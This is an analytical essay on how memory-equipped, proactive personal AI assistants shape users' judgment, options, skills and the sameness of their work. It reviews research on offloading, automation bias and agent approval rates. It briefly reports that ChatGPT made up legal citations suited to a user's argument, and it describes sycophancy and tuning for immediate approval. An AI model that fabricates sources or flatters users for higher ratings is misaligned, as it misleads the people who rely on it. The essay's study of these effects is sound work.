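# How personal AI assistants affect their users' judgment, skills and range of ideas

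## What personal assistants know about their users and how it shapes their answers

Personal AI assistants are programs that serve one user over time, remember earlier conversations, and can access the user's files, messages or calendar. They draft letters, plan trips and pay bills, and the newest versions start work before anyone asks. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released one in the autumn of 2026.

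Critics claim that personal AI assistants displace users' own judgment, narrow the options each user sees, make different people's work more alike, and weaken skills. People often treat these four claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. Much of that evidence comes from ordinary chatbots that hold no information about the user.

A language model computes each answer from the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and keeps nothing when the conversation ends. A chatbot that starts afresh each time therefore has only the present conversation to work from. A personal assistant runs the same kind of model, but other software adds text about the user, such as past conversations, stored preferences, a profile, documents and messages. This text is the user's personal context. Personalization means changing an answer's content or style because of who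 the user is.

### The products in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it opens a browser, fills in forms and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta (2026), it makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions before a dinner party. It asks before it sends an email or buys anything, keeps a full log of what it has done and plans to do, and forgets a stored fact when the user tells it to.

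OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents inside ChatGPT that work between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Since late October, some US subscribers have also received unprompted text messages from their dots.

Claude Duet is the newest of the three assistants and the hardest to get. Anthropic opened a waitlist on 21 October for US subscribers to two paid plans (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Duet sends a morning briefing, drafts replies and follows up on unfinished tasks. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, reports that it checks the user's accounts every few hours for things such as unpaid invoices, and can draft the reminders without being asked. In a sample exchange in Anthropic's *Claude Duet*,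 a café owner learns that the county's health permit form is already complete and that only the $640 fee needs approval. For existing customers, Duet also starts with whatever the ordinary Claude app has stored.

In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) considers Apple, the maker of Siri AI, well placed because the iPhone gives it access to data that users of other companies' assistants must first agree to hand over.

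Assistants can receive some of the most sensitive data without being always-on agents. ChatGPT users in the United States, including those who pay nothing, can link their financial accounts and ask about spending and investments, and some paying users can add a credit report. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record a similar feature for Claude, in beta, from 5 November. For connected apps in general, OpenAI offers permission levels from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". In September OpenAI changed the default for new health connections so that ChatGPT reads the health data whenever it is relevant, without asking each time, unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of its Health users had already chosen this option. Those users had already decided to connect their health data, so the figure is a poor guide to what anyone else would choose.

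The best figures on use are for Muse, and all of them come from Meta. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter used it on any given day. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on internal data showing that more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and that more than 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt, which leaves roughly a million who used it without asking it for anything. Memory alone reaches far more people, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* refers to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) left open whether ordinary consumers would grant agents more and more access, and this is still unknown.

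### From a remark to an answer

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is a bridge engineer in Pittsburgh who has two weeks to answer a job offer from a firm in Denver. Her assistant reads her mail, notes and calendar. Two years ago, at the end of a bad month, she told it that she never wanted to manage people again.

First, a language model reads the conversation and extracts what seems worth keeping, here perhaps "Ruth does not want to manage people". The note may well leave out the bad month. Products do this differently. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, wrote items down during the conversation, mostly in response to a strong cue such as an explicit instruction to remember. Since 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has gone through many past chats and combined information from them, including things the user never asked it to keep. Since July 2026, Claude's memory has consisted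 of separate entries sorted by category, which the model reads and updates during the conversation. Users can edit or delete each entry, and topics such as health or beliefs are left out unless the user allows them.

Some of what assistants store about their users is inferred. In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Caswell points out that a wrong assumption is much harder for users to see than a wrong fact, which they can spot and delete in seconds. Caswell adds that, according to OpenAI, the memory summary page may not show everything.

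The next step is retrieval. When Ruth asks what her options are with the Denver offer, the software compares her request with the stored items and picks the few that are closest in meaning. It usually does this by converting the request and the items into lists of numbers, which are close together when the meanings are similar. Her remark about managing people is a likely match. An event can also trigger a request. In ChatGPT, for example, a new email can start a task that the user defined weeks earlier.

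Last, the model writes its answer from the request and the retrieved items. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, put the whole sequence into three short expressions. Let *H* be the full history of conversations, *W* the writing step, *M* the resulting store, *q* the new request and *R* the retrieval step. Then

*M* = *W*(*H*), *r* = *R*(*M*, *q*), *y* ~ π(· | *q*, *r*)

where *r* stands for the retrieved items, π for the language model and *y* for the answer it generates. The thing to notice is that *H* does not appear in the last expression. Whatever the writing step left out, or the retrieval step failed to pick, cannot affect the answer.

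The alternative is to give the model the full history every time. It would then receive Ruth's remark along with the rest of the bad month and anything she said later about enjoying her work with two junior engineers. Tan and colleagues measured less variety in answers when a memory system had processed the history than when the model received all of it. But they capped the unrelated conversations in each test history at 30,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and a few years of anybody's mail would be many times longer. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as the record of a long task grows, requirements and earlier findings get buried in the context window or pushed out of it, and so fail to influence the decision they bear on. The paper is about agents working through long tasks, but the problem extends readily to an assistant with a long history with one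 user. Some selection is unavoidable, so the practical question is who can see and correct it.

No amount of good selection makes up for what never entered the record. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, state this as an inequality:

*I*(*S*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *H*)

Here *S* is the user's actual situation, *A* is the assistant's action, *H* is everything the assistant has observed, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that an assistant cannot fit its actions to the user's situation more closely than its observations allow. A better model can make better use of the same observations, but it cannot add facts about Ruth. Her calendar shows dinner with her father every Sunday, but not whether she would miss those dinners or be relieved to get away from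 them, which may be what matters for the decision she faces. The inequality sets only an upper limit, as Talebirad and colleagues note, so more observation does not necessarily mean better help.

### What users gain

There is a good case for giving assistants personal context. OpenAI published pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question, one with memory and one without. Asked what equipment an underwater photographer would need for automatic flash metering, ChatGPT without memory gave a general shopping list and left the user to check compatibility. With memory, it named a specific part for the user's camera and housing, and warned that probably no single trigger would work with both of the user's flash systems. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and chose these examples itself, but memory also spares users from explaining the same circumstances repeatedly.

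A second pair of answers planned a few free days in Singapore. The generic plan had the skyline, the old neighborhoods and dinner at a hawker centre, a hall of food stalls. The personalized one had a day at the wildlife parks, midday breaks in air conditioning and restaurants that take reservations. It also advised against the beach island of Sentosa and ranked hawker centres last because the user dislikes cramped seating. The personalized plan is probably better for someone with those tastes, but it also includes less of Singapore, and the same stored items produced both effects.

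Assistants also help by doing work that would otherwise not get done. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, the reviewer Lance Ulanoff says Muse found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply and sent it after he and Muse had edited it together. Siegler says people are well able to do most of these tasks but put them off until it is too late because they are tedious. Both are enthusiasts who wrote within weeks of the launches.

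Talebirad and colleagues cite research that is suggestive but somewhat indirect. In a field trial of a context-aware chatbot that lasted several weeks, participants who told it more about their circumstances got more specific and relevant suggestions, though people who choose to share more may also differ in other ways. Across 138 randomized studies, interventions that got people to monitor their progress toward a goal helped them reach it. An assistant that keeps records of progress might also help, but those studies did not test assistants. Much also depends on whose purposes the records serve, since a log of a student's drift away from stated goals can help the student notice the drift or help an advertiser exploit it. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with the company's advertising systems.

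Personal context can add considerations to a decision as well as remove them, so Ruth could gain considerably from it. Her assistant might find that the reply to Denver is due the week of her father's operation, or turn up a note from last spring in which she listed what she wanted from her next job.

### Four claims about one decision

Each of the four claims can be true of Ruth while the other three are false.

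Judgment means weighing reasons and deciding, as distinct from carrying out the decision. An assistant can displace a user's judgment even when it shows her every serious option. For example, Ruth's assistant might list accepting, declining, asking to work remotely and asking to start in a year, then recommend accepting, and Ruth might accept without weighing any of it. She would have seen the full range of options, her reply would be full of details that fit only her, and she would still be able to think through such a choice, but she would not have made this one herself.

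Now suppose Ruth uses her own judgment and weighs every option on the list carefully, but the list is incomplete. Her present employer has hinted that she could stay and lead the inspection team. The assistant leaves this option out because of the remark from two years ago, and Ruth, who is focused on Denver, does not think of it. This is preference narrowing, in which a user's own stored preferences reduce the range of useful options they see. Since each user's list is cut according to that user's history, this narrowing may well make people less alike.

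The third claim, homogenization, concerns many people at once. Ruth considers all her options, decides for herself and asks the assistant to improve her letter to Denver. Thousands of other applicants do the same, and their letters have the same structure and the same graceful second paragraph. The assistant hasn't changed anyone's choice or made anyone forget how to write a letter, but a recruiter who reads fifty of them learns less about each writer than before.

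Deskilling means losing an ability one already had. Ruth used to compare job offers in a spreadsheet, with rent, taxes and pension contributions. For two years the assistant has done these comparisons for her. She still reads the results, considers all the options and makes up her own mind, in her own words. But when she tries the comparison by hand, she is slow and forgets the state income tax. A younger colleague who has never made such a comparison has no skill to lose, and a study that groups the two together will confuse losing a skill with never having learned it.

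Different harms also need different remedies. Longer lists would help with narrowing but not with Ruth's spreadsheet. Sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and lock-in (letting a picture of the user's past override a present instruction) are failings in how the assistant behaves, and each might lead to any of several harms.

### Three things a study can measure

A researcher could judge whether the assistant was good for Ruth by grading the letter she wrote with its help, evaluating the decision she reached, or taking the assistant away and seeing how she manages. The results can conflict.

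Grading the letter measures the quality of assisted work, as do most of the companies' own memory tests. OpenAI, for example, checks whether ChatGPT recalls the right facts about a user, follows stated preferences and notices that time has passed. These checks are sensible, but an assistant could pass all of them and still have made Ruth's decision for her.

To study the decision, a researcher needs a comparison group to estimate what Ruth, or people like her, would have chosen without the assistant. A changed decision is not necessarily a worse one, since the assistant may have supplied a fact she lacked. Asking her that day whether the advice was good will not settle whether it was. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish the user's immediate approval, which an assistant can record, from the user's later, considered view of whether the action was beneficial, which it usually cannot. Ruth might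 rate the advice highly in May and regret choosing Denver by December. If its makers tune the assistant for immediate approval, it can get higher ratings without doing her any more good.

The unaided test measures what people can do once the assistant is gone. Its results can fall even as assisted work improves. This decline matters more when users are supposed to check the assistant's work, because someone who can still do the comparison themselves is much more likely to notice if the program leaves out the state income tax. For some skills, such as long division, it is reasonable to think the decline hardly matters if the assistant is always available.

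Researchers who assess people one at a time can find that every letter is excellent, every decision sound and every writer still capable, and still miss homogenization. They can see how similar the letters are only by comparing them with one another.

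## Cognitive offloading

When Ruth's assistant compares two job offers for her, it saves her mental work. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" so that it demands less thought. The paper's examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. Few people would worry about either, and the term implies no criticism.

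Offloading is easy to confuse with delegation, dependence and deskilling. If Ruth is choosing between job offers, she offloads when she has the assistant work out what a Denver salary is worth after tax. She delegates the decision when she lets it choose the job. She depends on it if she can't or won't compare offers without it, but she is deskilled only if she has lost the ability to compare them herself.

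Offloading can quickly turn into dependence. Medical Xpress' *Cognitive offloading* (2016) describes experiments in which Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin gave people hard trivia questions and let only some of them search the internet. Everyone then got easier questions and could search if they liked. Of those who had searched the first time, 30% did not try to answer any of the easy questions from memory, according to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*. They had presumably not forgotten the answers, so this was a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a 2026 review suggesting that relying on AI can erode specific learned skills but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient.

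### What makes people offload

People offload when they expect it to save effort, or when they think the tool will do better than they would. Suppose that getting a task right is worth *V* to someone. Let *p*ₛ be her estimate of her chance of getting it right alone and *p*ₜ her estimate of the chance with the tool, and let *c*ₛ and *c*ₜ be the effort she expects each way to cost her. She will tend to offload when

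*p*ₜ*V* − *c*ₜ > *p*ₛ*V* − *c*ₛ

This is a looser version of a model that Gilbert (2024) built for memory in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making*. In that model, keeping an item in memory uses limited capacity that something else could have used, while writing a reminder takes only a small physical effort.

Every term in the inequality is the person's own guess, and these guesses do seem to drive the choice to offload. *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* reports an experiment in which participants saved the items they found hardest to remember, and their confidence in their own memory predicted whether they later used what they had saved.

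People can also misjudge their use of AI. In an experiment described in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. The gap was wider on the easy versions of the tasks, at 20% against 38%. Some of these were as simple as adding 27 and 56, which a person could do in the time it takes to type the question. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved any time or effort.

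### From a shopping list to an unrequested plan

Gilbert uses a shopping list as an example of cognitive offloading in the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*. The shopper decides what to buy, writes it down and no longer has to remember it. She is worse off only if she leaves the list at home. In *Cognitive offloading increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko had people write out lists of words. The words on each list all suggested one further word that was not on it. People who expected to have their lists available later were more likely to "remember" words that were not on them.

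Satellite navigation is less clear-cut because the driver chooses the destination but the device chooses the route, so it takes over a small decision as well as a memory task. Most drivers are happy to give up that decision, but whether they also lose the skill is disputed. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, cites research in which people who had used GPS more over their lives had somewhat worse spatial memory, with correlations of −0.20 to −0.22. These correlations account for only 4 or 5% of the variation between people, though a follow-up found faster decline in heavier users. But Gilbert tells Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that maps reduced people's incentive to memorize routes, not their capacity to do so.

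In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine a man named Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and is therefore part of his mind.

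"The Extended Mind" argues that the notebook Otto uses to make up for his memory loss is part of his mind. If that is right, it is odd to say that he has offloaded anything, since the work never left his mind. Risko and Gilbert's definition of offloading still covers him, because looking something up is a physical action that replaces remembering. Otto also shows that people can depend on a tool without losing a skill because of it. He could hardly manage without the notebook, but his memory loss was caused by Alzheimer's disease.

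Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he trusts its entries automatically and consciously endorsed each of them at some point. A personal assistant's memory often fails the endorsement condition because it includes inferences the user has never seen, but users may trust it anyway. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers secretly altered people's external notes. Participants rarely noticed, and they often remembered the inserted items as if they had been there all along.

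Finally, suppose Ruth has not started thinking about the Denver offer when she opens her morning briefing and finds a plan for it: accept by Friday, rent for six months, and fly home once a month to see her father. She has offloaded nothing by Risko and Gilbert's definition, because she did nothing to make the task easier. If she adopts the plan unchanged, she has in effect delegated the decision without choosing to. The definition was made for people who decide to use a tool, so it does not cover work that an assistant starts unasked.

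### When the assistant goes first

A person using a notebook or calculator still has to decide what to write down or add up. But an assistant that summarizes a user's mail also selects which parts the user will think about. If it generates ideas, it supplies the alternatives the user will compare, and if it recommends one, it has also done some of the comparing. Risko tells Pillay that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours." *Cognitive Debt* describes a related proposal by Chiriatti and colleagues, who call AI "System 0" because it shapes information before people apply either intuition or deliberate reasoning to it.

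Unrequested help also reverses the effort in the inequality. Offloading usually takes a little effort, such as writing a list or typing a question, and a person who doesn't make that effort has to do the thinking themselves. Once a finished plan is on the screen, Ruth can accept it with one tap, and she has to make an effort *not* to offload, by putting the plan aside and starting from her own view.

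There is some evidence that it matters when people turn to AI. In a study reported by Pillay, researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto asked people to analyze documents and argue a case. Having AI from the start improved performance when time was short, but made it worse when people had enough time, partly because they remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the model's initial framing. People who turned to AI late, after thinking the problem through, engaged more deeply with opposing views. The participants were doing a set task, not receiving unrequested plans based on their own mail. But a proactive assistant steps in early by design, so I expect the same problem there, at least for decisions that people have time to think about.

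### What the surveys measured

Much of the public alarm about offloading is based on surveys. In the three best-known ones, people answered questions about AI tools in general or about chatbots at work and in class. None specifically covered assistants with long-term memory.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. Each described three real uses and said whether they had thought critically. Workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the 936 usable examples. With each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, the odds that a worker reported critical thinking fell by about half. With each extra point of confidence in their own ability, the odds rose by about 30%. Workers' general trust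 in AI made no detectable difference.

*People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) presented this as evidence of atrophy. But Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation. Ruth, for example, might have told them that she trusts a chatbot completely to fix the grammar in an email and barely checks it, but trusts it less on Colorado income tax and looks everything up. Her answers would show the pattern that Lee and colleagues found even if AI had not reduced her thinking at all, since the grammar needed less thought. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some workers, when reporting on their own thinking, confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking.

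*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and reported that heavier AI users were worse critical thinkers, partly because of offloading. The study deserves much less weight than it has received. Its questions on offloading are about search engines, smartphones and digital devices, and one is about whether technology has made finding information faster than in the past. The paper refers to an established test of critical thinking, but the critical-thinking items in the published questionnaire are all self-ratings, such as how often respondents compare sources. Nearly half the sample held doctorates.

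Gerlich's figures are also inconsistent. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. For offloading and critical thinking, the two figures are −0.48 and −0.75. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. Even in the corrected paper, the table that Gerlich cites as showing an effect of AI use on critical thinking has no row for AI use.

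In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their trust in generative AI, their routine use of it and their habits of thought. Students whose routine use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection, 0.41 below on critical thinking and 0.21 below on the need to understand things. Neither seniority nor experience with AI changed the pattern.

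These are sizeable associations, but the students reported their AI use and their habits in the same questionnaire, on one occasion. Choudhuri and colleagues built a statistical model in which trust leads to use and use leads to weaker habits, but that order comes from their theory, not from the data. The same negative correlations could appear if students who were already less curious were more likely to take up AI, or if a heavy course load pushed students toward AI and left them less time to reflect. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causes. To find out whether AI use reduces thinking, researchers have to assign access to AI at random and then measure what people do, as in the experiments that test people after taking the AI away.

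### Misjudging one's own performance

Experiments have told us more about the guesses that lead people to offload. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and asked them to estimate how well they had done. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, which gave participants a reason to judge themselves honestly, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the first study had 246 participants and the second had 452. It also reports that, in the first study, people with AI scored about 3 points above the normal level for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

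People also overestimate themselves without AI, and the weakest performers usually do so most. The ChatGPT users, however, overestimated themselves by about the same amount at every level of performance. *Cognitive Debt* notes that people who knew more about AI tended to be more overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* offers a plausible reason. Novices can normally see their inexperience in their own essays, but lose that signal when they use AI because the essay reads well regardless of the writer's skill.

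In the inequality, this means that *p*ₜ is too high. The comparison would come out the same if people inflated *p*ₛ just as much, but they may not. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, those who worked without AI underestimated their score on a six-item final test by 0.93 points on average. The other four groups also underestimated theirs, by 0.53 to 0.68 points, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The two experiments used different tasks, so their results are only loosely comparable. But if people overrate what they achieve with AI and underrate what they can do alone, both errors make them more likely to offload.

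Misjudging how much effort AI saves has the same effect. *Cognitive Debt* cites a trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers, working on their own code, took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and today's are far better, so the slowdown may well be out of date, as may the size of the errors on the law school test, which participants took with GPT-4o's help. It is less clear that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them. Someone can later check the answer to a logic problem, but Ruth may never find out whether her assistant's advice on Denver was better than what she would have come up with herself.

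### Where the saved effort goes

Defenders of offloading reply that people can put the effort they save into harder and more valuable work. Gilbert's model supports this for memory, since writing one thing down leaves room to remember another. An accountant who stops adding columns by hand, for example, has more time to check whether the figures make sense.

Lee and colleagues' survey partly supports this. Workers described spending less effort on gathering information, solving problems and producing drafts, and more on checking facts, fitting the output to their needs and steering the AI. A lawyer had to verify the laws that ChatGPT cited because it tended to make up ones that suited his argument. But the ratings show only a limited shift. Evaluation, which includes checking quality, took more effort with AI in about 16% of the examples, compared with 4 or 5% for each of the other kinds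 of thinking, but it took less effort in 55%. Some of the extra effort was also hardly an improvement, as when one programmer found that fitting AI-written code into his own took more work than writing it himself.

Clark's favorite example is the board game Go. *Cognitive Debt* recounts that after AI systems revealed new strategies, human players became more inventive and explored long-neglected parts of the game instead of just copying the machine's moves. This is encouraging, but Go players learn from AI and then have to play without it, which is quite different from having it play for them.

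The reply that offloading leads to better thinking holds only if offloading saves effort and people spend that effort on something more demanding. On the simple tasks in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, it apparently didn't save effort. Lee and colleagues asked about effort within each task, not about what workers did with their time afterwards. If Ruth's assistant saves her an evening of spreadsheets, she might think about whether she wants to leave Pittsburgh, or she might watch television. Either could be a good use of the evening, but only the first would support the reply.

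## Automation complacency and automation bias

People who use an assistant are supposed to spend some of the effort they save on checking its work. Researchers studied how well people check machines long before language models existed, mostly with pilots and factory operators, and they describe two ways that checking fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the evidence on both.

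Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of weighing the other available evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent bias.

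The resulting mistakes are errors of omission or commission. Suppose the firm in Denver moves its deadline forward. If Ruth's morning briefing leaves out the message and she misses the deadline because nothing prompted her to look, she has made an error of omission. If the briefing gives the wrong date and she goes by it, even though the firm's letter with the right date is on her desk, she has made an error of commission.

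Neither mistake proves that Ruth trusted the assistant too much. If the briefing has been right every morning for two years, it is sensible to rely on it, even though doing so will occasionally lead to a mistake. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that she should have checked more, given how often the briefing is wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how long checking takes.

### Why people are poor monitors

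Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about factory automation in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

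Bainbridge also argued that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task" even for an attentive operator. The computer may decide faster than the operator and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgment is not good enough, human judgment is a poor standard for checking the computer's decisions.

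People can also rely on automation too little. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested for complacency directly. Forty people flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed the same. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People caught about 82% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. When monitoring was their only task, people did it very well whether or not the reliability varied.

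So the participants could spot the failures, but they were busy, and a system that always behaved the same way gave them little reason to check it. To some extent this is a reasonable way to divide one's attention. People use personal assistants the same way, since the point of having one is to do something else while it works.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. All of them had instruments that were always correct. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations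 that contradicted both their training and the instruments.

The students did worse with a mostly reliable aid than with no aid, but their instruments already showed them everything they needed, so the aid had little to add. An assistant that reads several hundred messages a week for someone who would never get through them adds much more, and that benefit might outweigh the same lapses in checking.

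### Two hundred emails

Suppose Ruth's assistant drafts 200 emails a month and 2% of them contain an error that matters. That makes four bad drafts. Ruth reads everything and catches half the errors, so two go out. If *N* is the number of drafts, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of errors that she catches, the number of errors sent is

*U* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

A better model cuts the error rate tenfold, to 0.2%, so the assistant now makes 0.4 errors a month. Ruth notices the improvement and starts reading only one draft in five, chosen at random. She still spots half the errors in what she reads, so she catches 10% of them overall and sends 0.36 a month. If she stops reading altogether, she sends 0.4. Either way, she sends far fewer errors than when she read every word of the old model's drafts. Her checking caught half the errors, so giving it up can at most double the number she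 sends, and the new model makes only a tenth as many.

| Situation | Drafts | Error rate | Errors made | Share caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth reads everything | 200 | 2% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Better model, she reads one in five | 200 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.36 |
| Better model, she reads none | 200 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Better model, she reads none, more drafts | 1,500 | 0.2% | 3 | 0% | 3 |
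| A very careful reader, old model | 200 | 2% | 4 | 95% | 0.2 |
| The same reader stops reading, better model | 200 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |

The total can still rise in two ways. If Ruth reads nothing, she will send more errors than before once the assistant writes over 1,000 emails a month, which is conceivable for a program that starts work unasked. And someone who used to catch 95% of the errors will send twice as many after they stop checking, even with the better model. With a tenfold improvement, anyone who used to catch more than 90% will send more errors if they stop checking, so the best checkers have the most to lose.

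The same numbers can be used to work out how much checking is warranted. Suppose reading a draft takes Ruth a minute and gives her a 50% chance of spotting an error if there is one. If 2% of drafts contain an error, reading one is worthwhile when an error would cause her more than 100 minutes of trouble. At 0.2%, an error would have to cause more than 1,000 minutes of trouble, or about 17 hours. Few emails are that important, but her reply to Denver is. She could let lunch invitations go out unread without being complacent, but not that reply.

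This assumes that Ruth knows the error rate, but she sees only the errors she catches. Suppose 2% of drafts are still wrong, but she now reads only one in five. In about two months out of three, she will find nothing wrong in the 40 drafts she reads. She could easily conclude that the assistant has become more reliable, while three or four errors a month go out under her name.

### Wrong answers from language models

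Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot that had no personal context, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Those who worked alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was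 not. They were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for those who worked alone, and their confidence did not fall detectably when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because, in their view, people stop deliberating altogether. But they mainly measured people's answers, chatbot use and confidence, which cannot show whether anyone stopped thinking. The 80% figure also overstates the effect. People working alone got more than half their answers wrong, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot would probably have made a mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is the better measure of harm.

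People with access to the chatbot still did slightly better overall than people without it, although it was right on only about half the puzzles. If people had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, access would have raised their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Today's assistants get far more than half of such questions right. The results are therefore good evidence that people do not tell right answers from wrong ones very well, but weaker evidence that they rely on AI too much.

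In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they worked without it. Users of a personal assistant are seldom paid for correct answers or told immediately whether an answer is right.

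Physicians make similar mistakes in their own field. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI to receive either sound diagnostic advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases. Those who received the faulty advice scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. Every physician had AI advice, so the trial did not test whether faulty advice is worse than none. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations from a decision-support system for reading mammograms made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow them.

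In all these experiments, people had the puzzle or the case in front of them, and the researchers supplied far more errors than a good assistant would make. The high error rate could bias the results in either direction. People may become suspicious when they keep running into mistakes and stop looking for them when they hardly ever see one.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers, and the best data on how people supervise them come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompted the user to approve each action under its original settings. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted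 the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users change their strategy, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions may also rise partly because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, so they have to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start. The figures do not show how many of the agent's mistakes newer or experienced users caught.

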